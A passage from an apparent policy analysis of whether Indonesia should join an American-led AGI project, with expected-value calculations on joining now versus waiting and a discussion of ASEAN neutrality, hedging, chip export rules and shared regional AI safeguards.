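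Success also requires both that the AGI works and that the founders keep their promises to a country with about 1% of the votes. If Indonesia thought there was a 60% chance that the technology would work and a 50% chance that the founders would then keep their promises, p would be only 30%.

The founders could lower the break-even chance by covering part of Indonesia's losses. If they covered half the losses from a $14 billion boycott, it would fall from 20% to 10%. The San Francisco Declaration calls for coordinated efforts against economic coercion, which is a start, but coordination alone would not compensate Indonesia. The founders could also threaten to cut off countries that stayed outside. That would raise B, since members would escape the punishment, but Indonesia would be no better off than if nobody had invited it.

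#### The value of waiting

A guaranteed right to join later changes the result a good deal. Indonesia could wait to see whether the project worked, and risk its Chinese business only if it did. Waiting would lose it some fraction d of the benefit, because the gains would start later. With the guarantee, waiting is worth:

p × ((1 − d) × B − C)

If B is $70 billion, C is $14 billion and p is 30%, joining at once is worth 0.3 × 70 − 14, or $7 billion. If delay reduces the benefit by a tenth (d = 0.1), waiting is worth 0.3 × (63 − 14), or $14.7 billion. The two options are worth the same when p equals C ÷ (C + dB), which is 14 ÷ 21, or 67%. Indonesia should join at once only if p is above that threshold, compared with 20% when there is no second chance.

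The guarantee has to be believable. If Indonesia saw only an even chance that the founders would honour it, waiting would be worth about $7.4 billion, hardly more than joining at once. The founders might not want to give a firm guarantee, because every other country they invited would have the same reason to wait while the founders paid for the risky part.

Fast AI progress makes waiting less attractive if each year of delay reduces the benefit by more. If Indonesia needs three years to see whether the project works and loses 10% of the benefit each year, d is 30%, and joining at once is better only if p is above 40%. If it loses 20% each year, the threshold falls to 25%. Once the total loss reaches 80%, the guarantee has no value and the threshold is back to 20%.

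But Indonesia might also learn the result sooner if progress were faster. If it took 18 months instead of three years, at 20% a year, d would again be 30% and the threshold 40%. So faster progress alone is not a reason to hurry. Indonesia would have a better reason if the members were about to make a decision they could not reverse, such as which values to give the system, and would listen to a country with so few votes.

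### Is neutrality becoming a liability?

The State Department's draft letter is the bluntest statement of the view that countries can no longer stay neutral. In a milder version concerning China, Vu Duc argues in *ASEAN* that Beijing does not need Southeast Asian countries to take its side, because their refusal to take sides already prevents a coalition against it. As these countries grow more dependent on Chinese trade, they may have less room to make independent decisions. Dylan Loh, quoted in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), observes that the United States and China are now much more willing to publicly pressure countries in the region, which makes it harder to avoid offending one of them.

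Neutrality had also been good for business. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* lists neutrality among South-east Asia's attractions for American and Chinese technology companies, but the November chip rule makes it harder to serve both.

The best reply is that alignment has not protected anyone from the same problems. The chip rule still covers Singapore, and India lost access to Anthropic's best models along with everyone else. If members and non-members face the same problems, neutrality can't be the cause. An AGI treaty might give its members firmer rights, but Indonesia should check that the text grants them rather than assume that they come with joining.

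Wong and colleagues think that hedging still works "to a surprising degree". A former Malaysian trade minister said that neutrality included getting chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. Malaysia can take this position because it does 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging. Wong and colleagues also point out that Chinese models are much cheaper, and that Chinese companies lead in using AI in factories and logistics. In their account, Indonesia hedges by offering land and power to whoever wants to build.

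They published this on 5 September, ten weeks before the chip rule, and their Indonesian example shows the difficulty. Firmus is Australian, so its Batam campus does not seem to qualify for the exemption for American companies and would need licences for any chips that had not yet arrived. Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption*, by Tobias Burgers and Tran Thao Nguyen, adds that national hedging has mostly produced local versions of American and Chinese models, not systems the countries control. Hedging seems to work well when both powers sell something similar, as they do with ordinary AI services. It works much less well for the best chips, and it would probably fail for AGI if only one side had it.

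Burgers and Tran want Southeast Asian countries to hedge together. They take up a proposal for an "Airbus for ASEAN AI", in which national laboratories and companies would build models jointly, as European countries did with aircraft. Vietnam Investment Review's *Regional cooperation crucial as Southeast Asia's AI boom accelerates* reports a similar argument from the Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade. ASEAN's members are bidding against one another for the same investors. Indonesia offers AI and data-centre investors tax breaks of up to 20 years, while Thailand offers up to eight. If members agreed to limit these breaks, they could all collect more tax, and most investors would still have to build somewhere in the region.

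Simanjuntak sees the ASEAN digital economy agreement signed in November as a possible basis for joint talks on Pax Silica, because it would give members common standards to negotiate from. But several members, including Indonesia, had already made their own minerals deals with Washington by then. Members have also split over the AI organisations, and Vu Duc notes that China prefers to deal with them separately. An ASEAN position on an AGI project would need the consent of the Philippines, an American ally, and of Cambodia and Laos, which are close to China, so it would probably be too vague to bargain with.

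Common safeguards look more achievable. A commentary in The Jakarta Post argues that the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September sets no shared standards or reporting thresholds and does not include Southeast Asia. It calls for ASEAN to build its own protections, since banks and public agencies across the region will soon run American and Chinese systems. Few ASEAN members can evaluate an advanced model, but Singapore could do most of the testing and share the results. Indonesia could use them without giving up a minerals deal or choosing between Washington and Beijing.
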